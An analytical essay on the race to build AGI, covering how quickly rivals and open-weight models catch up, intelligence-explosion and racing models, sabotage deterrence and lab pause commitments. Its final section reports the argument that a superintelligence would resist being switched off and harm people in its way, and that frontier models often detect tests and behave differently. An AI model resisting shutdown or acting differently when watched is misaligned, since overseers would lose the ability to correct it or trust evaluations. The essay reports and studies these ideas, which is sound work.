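In May 2023 SemiAnalysis published a Google engineer's leaked memo under the title "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI". A moat is an advantage that rivals can't easily copy. The weights of Meta's LLaMA model had leaked two months earlier, and volunteers were improving on it. They used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest of the model unchanged, so one person could customize a model cheaply on a single computer. The engineer argued that many people sharing such improvements would outpace a company that kept retraining giant models, and that customers wouldn't pay for a restricted model once free ones were as good.

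The memo was wrong about who would catch up. The strongest open-weight models come from well-funded companies, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a hobbyist's computer. But the memo was right that labs would struggle to keep ideas to themselves. A small academic team with limited public information came close to reproducing DeepMind's protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 within seven months. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several labs had their own reasoning models within months.

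Ideas spread through published papers and through researchers who change employers, as in Meta's hiring drive. An open-weight release also lets anyone examine a model's design. Leaders benefit from these channels too, since OpenAI can read DeepSeek's papers. Copying also takes time. If a training run lasts three months, to use Epoch AI's example, a follower that knew the whole recipe on release day would still be three months behind.

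Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, helps followers catch up. Epoch AI estimates that it can cut the compute a follower needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold. The distilled model usually performs worse than the one it learned from. When DeepSeek used its R1 model to train smaller ones, a model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition where R1 scored 79.8%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

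### How many months behind

A lab's lead is the time a rival would need to match its present ability. Leads among the top labs have been short. According to Epoch AI's scores and release dates, another lab matched GPT-5 after 103 days, Gemini 3 Pro after 23, GPT-5.2 Pro after 56 and Gemini 3.1 Pro after 14. No rival had matched GPT-5.4 Pro by the end of May 2026, twelve weeks after its release. The margins of error on these scores are wider than most of the differences between them, so the exact day counts are unreliable.

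Open-weight models trail by more:

| Ability | Lag of the best open-weight models | Date of estimate |
|---|---|---|
| General, Epoch AI's index | About 3 months | October 2025 |
| General, Epoch AI's index | About 4 months | May 2026 |
| Cybersecurity, UK government institute | 4 to 7 months | August 2026 |
| Furniture assembly, Epoch AI | About 7 months | September 2026 |
| Cybersecurity, Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 |

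The UK figure comes from Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The estimates don't show a steady narrowing, despite that headline. Epoch AI's estimate of the general gap grew slightly, and the later figures in the table measure different abilities. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which a leader jumps ahead and others replicate what it did, so whether open models seem to be catching up depends on when someone measures the gap.

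The gap between public releases can also understate a lab's lead, because the leading labs have stronger models that they haven't released. If a lab finishes a model four months before releasing it, and an open-weight developer publishes a matching model four months after that release, as soon as it is finished, the real gap is eight months. Secrecy would also limit distillation, since competitors can't train on the answers of a model they can't use.

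### Could a Chinese lab be first?

According to Epoch AI, every model at the top of its index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives the model a score of 55, which put it ahead of Astra and Gemini 4 Argon in October and three points behind Claude Opus 5.5. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports a score of 46 to 47 by December, 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models. A finished model doesn't get worse, so the index or the settings had probably changed, and the two scores aren't comparable. The gap may have grown because a harder test can spread scores further apart, and because American labs had released new models in the meantime.

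Chinese labs get these results with much less compute. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with less than a tenth of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-5, although the GPT-5 figure is speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2, compared with 150.0 for GPT-5.

How much of this efficiency comes from distillation is disputed. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens of those outputs, while about four billion are enough to distill R1. Brookings argues that distillation alone does not easily explain the narrow gap between Kimi K3 and the best American models, and points to China's talent and resources.

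Distillation on that scale would save a lab a great deal of work, but it doesn't replace reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. Kimi K3.1 Pro also outscored several of its possible teachers. That is hard to do by imitation, though a model can learn from more than one teacher.

Chips are a bigger constraint. US export controls limit what Chinese labs can buy, and Chinese manufacturers can't yet make up the difference. The Information reported in September 2026 that component shortages could delay the chips DeepSeek wants (*DeepSeek Plans Major Huawei Chip Order in New AI Data Center*). In late November, EconoTimes reported that US limits on computing could push the next model from Z.ai, another leading Chinese lab, into 2027 and stretch the time between Moonshot's releases from six months to a year or more.

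Chinese labs are also short of money. By Epoch AI's count, China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

China has an advantage in electricity, generating more than twice as much as the United States. Plentiful power lets a data center make up for weaker chips by running more of them, but only if enough chips have been made.

The case for a Chinese lab coming first is strongest if AGI takes a long time to build. Chinese researchers already get more out of each chip, and domestic chip production could catch up in the 2030s. China's latest Five-Year Plan also suggests growing state interest in AGI. If progress then depended on a new method rather than more compute, a lab used to working with limited compute could find it first.

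Labs that copy the leaders may struggle to overtake them in the next few years. Copying can bring a lab close to the frontier, but passing it takes new ideas, and American organizations control most of the compute for trying them. US labs can also run more instances of the best models to speed up their own research. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much for two or three years.

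The case against is therefore much stronger than the case for if AGI arrives by 2029. But Metaculus forecasters see a substantial chance that it will arrive much later, and by the mid-2030s export controls may have done more to build up China's chip industry than to hold back its labs.

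## Whether it matters who builds AGI first

The leads measured so far have lasted only weeks or months, but some writers think that even a short lead could become permanent. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and power large enough for "complete world domination".

Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the military version of this idea in 2024. He argued that during a rapid intelligence explosion, a lead of "mere months" could be the difference between roughly human-level AI and AI far beyond it. He thought the resulting military advantage would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents (passages quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). Nuclear weapons deter an attack because some of them would survive a first strike. AI might remove that protection if it could locate hidden submarines and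 mobile launchers, or shoot down nearly every missile (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, *Superintelligence Strategy*, 2025).

### How months could become years

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, model a version in which software improves while compute stays fixed. It begins when a company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. They assume that nobody pauses for safety checks or legal review.

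What happens next depends on a parameter called r, roughly the number of times software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of total research effort. If r is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last. If it is below 1, new ideas get harder to find faster than the AI workforce grows, and progress slows again. Davidson and Houlden put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They also estimate software progress would start out 2 to 32 times as fast as in recent years, with a median of 8.

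They estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would be compressed into one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten would. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers. The forecast is cautious in assuming fixed compute, since labs would probably keep adding chips, but aggressive in assuming that humans cause no delays.

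AI does a growing share of this research. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). OpenAI said that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

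Neither number measures how much faster research has become. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be about 1.35 times as fast (1/(1 − 0.26)). By the same arithmetic, a tenfold speed-up would require AI to do 90% of the work instantly. Anthropic said in August that AI made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

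The feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research doesn't seem strong enough to sustain itself yet. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that for the loop to sustain itself, each one-point gain on Epoch AI's index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the actual effect at 9%, though they think it has been rising.

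Now suppose one lab does reach a tenfold speed-up, and its nearest rival is three months behind. By the time the rival reaches the same point, the leader has made progress that would have taken thirty months at the old pace. If both labs then continue at the faster speed, the leader is still three months ahead, but the difference in ability is as large as thirty months used to produce. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, warns that a widening gap of this kind would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

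Ord also gives a reason to doubt the most extreme models, in which ability rises toward infinity within a finite time. He shows that this can happen only if the time for each round of improvement shrinks rapidly toward zero. A lab that needs at least a week to train and test each new system can't meet that condition, although its progress could still be extremely fast.

### Why a lead might not be decisive

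In the thirty-month example, the rival gets no help from AI until it reaches the leader's starting point. But a lab three months behind would already have AI that is almost as good. If that AI made its research four times faster, the lab would reach the leader's starting point in about three weeks, and the leader would then be ahead by only seven and a half months of progress at the old pace.

There may also be no single step at which an advantage becomes decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, imagine AI passing through numbered levels of ability. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Coming first would then matter only if the leader could get very far ahead before anyone responded.

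Rivals could also steal the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rate AI companies' security at two or three on a five-level scale, where level five can withstand the best-resourced state hackers. A thief would still need enough chips to run the stolen model at scale, so theft would help a government with large data centers much more than it would help a small lab.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues from history that leads in AI don't last. The United States had about ten times China's AI computing infrastructure and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion, yet this didn't produce a lasting gap in ability. This is good evidence about ordinary competition but weaker evidence about an intelligence explosion, because no lab had one under way.

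Finally, a lab with better software would still need hardware. Even with a million brilliant AI researchers, it could have to wait for the compute to run their experiments. Armies also need drones, missiles and factories. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who think military strength will continue to depend on having large numbers of important weapons. Cyberweapons are the main exception, since a lab could copy them instantly. Hendrycks and colleagues mention one that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure, but they say it would leave nuclear deterrence intact.

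*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that the political scientist James Fearon argues countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. If he is right, even a very large lead in AI would not be enough to dominate countries with nuclear weapons, though it could still bring enormous wealth and influence.

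Bostrom's scenario therefore requires a large speed-up, rivals who fail to copy or steal it, and a leader who turns research into physical power before they catch up. Needing all three makes a decisive advantage less likely than Aschenbrenner suggests, but the chance isn't negligible, since a large speed-up looks more plausible than it did a year ago.

### Racing toward a shared catastrophe

If building AGI could cause a catastrophe, it seems natural that the danger would slow everyone down. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it might not. Let p be the chance that the first AGI is safe, V the value of the prize, I the cost of building it and D the damage from a catastrophe, which falls on both players. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

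Leader = pV − (1 − p)D − I

Follower = −(1 − p)D

The damage term, D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Leading is better whenever pV is greater than I, however large D is.

With invented values of 50% for p, 100 for V, 10 for I and 1,000 for D, the leader expects −460 and the follower −500. Both expect a large loss, but leading is better by 40. The gap would still be 40 if D were ten times larger. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of cases in which players go ahead despite expecting a loss, and this range widens as D grows.

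The canceling depends on p being the same whoever goes first. Tan relaxes this assumption for a player who thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's, and the difference between the payoffs becomes:

Leader − Follower = p(self)V − I + D(p(self) − p(rival))

The last term makes such a player more eager to race, but it changes sign if racing itself makes catastrophe more likely. Suppose that a player who races has a 50% chance of building a safe AGI, while a player who holds back gives its rival enough time to raise that chance to 60%. With the other numbers unchanged, racing still yields −460, but holding back yields −400. Holding back is better whenever D is above 400.

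Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give a good reason to think that racing raises the risk. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study the systems at each level of ability before more powerful ones replace them. Labs in a close race also have less reason to devote people and compute to safety.

Even so, holding back helps only if the rival uses the extra time. If the rival would rush anyway, p stays the same and the damage cancels again. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) presents a related model in which pausing is rational if a catastrophe would be harmful enough. But in the model, fear of the other side's first-mover advantage tends to outweigh this when the two sides are nearly level, as the top American labs are now.

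Sharing the prize would reduce the pressure to go first. In Tan's model, if the follower receives half of V, the leader gains nothing from going first and still incurs I. There is no obvious way to hold a company or state to a promise to share once it has overwhelming power, although *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that AI itself might help make such commitments credible.

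### Deterrence by sabotage

States might also prevent anyone from winning. Hendrycks and colleagues call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

They reason that a state pursuing superintelligence threatens all the others, because it may dominate them if it succeeds, and it endangers everyone if it loses control of its AI. Other states therefore have a strong reason to sabotage the project, first with covert operations or cyberattacks and, in the extreme case, by striking its data centers. According to MAIM, states will expect this and not make the attempt. On this view, no state could win the race to superintelligence, and Hendrycks and colleagues think the major powers are already close to this situation.

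Deterrence requires states to see what their rivals are doing. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and measurements of its abilities are often wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues propose espionage and greater transparency into data centers. Those measures should reveal a huge training run, but they are less likely to reveal a better algorithm, which could let a state get the same results from a smaller, less visible data center.

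States must also believe the threat. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless, especially if its leaders regard superintelligence as science fiction. They think an attack would become more likely if an intelligence explosion were clearly under way, but by then it might be too late to stop it. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. The example is less reassuring than they suggest, because the United States didn't go through with it and China got the bomb.

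The third worry is escalation. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree in advance on how they would respond to particular actions, and to build data centers far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that better defenses could rule out the milder options. If cyberattacks stopped working, the only remaining threat might be a missile strike on a nuclear power, possibly based on a mistaken guess about what a building contained.

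MAIM looks more likely to delay superintelligence than to prevent it permanently, because better chips and algorithms will keep shrinking the project that saboteurs have to find. It also applies mainly to states, so it is little help in deciding whether Anthropic, Google or OpenAI should be ahead within the United States.

### Should a careful lab lead?

Many people at the leading labs accept that AGI is dangerous and argue that this is why they should build it first. They reason that if somebody will build it anyway, the world is better off if the most careful developer does. In Tan's formula, with D at 1,000, a lab that thinks its own AGI would be ten percentage points safer than a rival's has an extra 100 units of reason to race, equal to the whole prize. This extra incentive increases with the lab's fear of catastrophe.

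Several labs can believe this at once. Tan says Altman, Musk and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, have each used a version of the argument. At most one of them can be running the safest lab, and if they all hurry, even that lab has less time to be careful.

The argument also requires the careful lab to use its lead by slowing down when the danger is greatest. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how much time that might gain. In an illustrative model of two countries, a follower six months behind takes 12 months to catch a leader that stops completely. The follower gets most of its early progress from the leader's ideas, and it has fewer of them left to draw on as the gap closes. A follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in only 4.4 months. The second case is closer to the position of the top American labs, whose leads are usually much shorter than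 six months. A careful lab could therefore gain some weeks for safety work, which would help but would not be nearly enough to solve the problem.

OpenAI's 2018 Charter promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The Charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, but says a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

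This is one of the few commitments by any lab that would directly reduce racing. OpenAI could easily avoid it, because the Charter names no outside judge of whether a rival is careful enough or close enough to AGI. OpenAI's April 2026 principles omit the promise, but the Charter remains on its website, so it is unclear whether the company still considers itself bound. If Brockman is right that OpenAI has already reached AGI, the promise has lapsed unused, because no rival can now get there first.

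OpenAI's leadership still worries about the race. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September 2026 for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. OpenAI had just published an account of how AI was speeding up its research.

Anthropic argues that powerful AI is coming whether or not Anthropic builds it, so safety-focused developers should be among the leaders. It says a frontier lab can study the most capable models, show that safeguards are practical, and influence competitors and governments. Anthropic has to be near the front to do these things, but it doesn't have to be first for most of them.

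For several years, Anthropic also had a policy of pausing if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, reasoning that stopping alone would let less careful developers set the pace. In Tan's terms, that is a sensible response to rivals who would rush regardless. It also removes much of the difference between Anthropic leading and another lab leading, since a lab that won't stop unless its competitors do will behave much like them when the race is close.

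On November 18, 2026, a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited the February decision. The signers included computer scientist Judea Pearl and psychologist Steven Pinker, and the organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

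Anthropic had already answered the charge in earlier statements. The Decoder reported that the company had said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic said it would expect its figures on AI-led research to change if developers coordinated to slow down, as Amodei has urged. It also planned to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems and data.

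This answers the accusation of hypocrisy fairly well, because a company can, without contradiction, want everyone to slow down and refuse to slow down alone. It doesn't show that Anthropic is safe. But the statement doesn't refute Anthropic's main argument, that it is safer than whoever would take its place, because that could be true even if Anthropic is unsafe.

A coordinated pause would have its own time limit. Compute keeps growing while development is frozen, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that cheats can reach the frontier. In one of Gan's examples, an agreement stays worthwhile to both countries for about 19 months, or nearly 32 if monitoring costs half as much.

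### If no builder could control it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, think it doesn't matter whether a careful lab comes first. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that no company or government could control a superintelligence built with anything like present methods.

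Their argument begins with how developers train these systems, which is by adjusting billions of numbers until a model behaves well, rather than by writing its goals directly. Many different goals could produce the same good behavior in training, so a superintelligence would probably have goals its makers never intended. It would also have reason to acquire resources and prevent anyone from switching it off. People would die because they were in the way, even if the system wasn't hostile to them. Its makers wouldn't get a second attempt because it would be far more capable than they are.

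If that is right, a careful American lab, a reckless one and a Chinese lab would all produce the same result. A lead would be useful only because it gave the leader time to stop. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want an international ban on building superintelligence, and Anthropic's safety record compared with other labs is almost irrelevant to them.

Their critics mainly dispute the premise that lessons from weaker systems won't carry over to a superintelligence. Clara Collier, reviewing the book in the magazine *Asterisk*, objected that this premise depends on a sudden jump in ability, for which the book gives little argument. If progress is more gradual, each generation of AI gives researchers a chance to find and fix problems, and somewhat weaker systems can help supervise stronger ones. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that Google DeepMind's safety plan relies on that kind of help.

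Some evidence supports Yudkowsky and Soares's premise. Rendall and colleagues report that frontier models can frequently tell when someone is testing them and sometimes behave differently as a result, so tests are already an imperfect guide to how models behave elsewhere. But researchers found this problem in systems too weak to take over, and they can now work on it. Whether they have enough time depends partly on how fast the labs are going, and a very rapid intelligence explosion would make the premise much more plausible. Who builds AGI first matters most if controlling it is possible but difficult, because the lab's skill and willingness to wait could then change the outcome.
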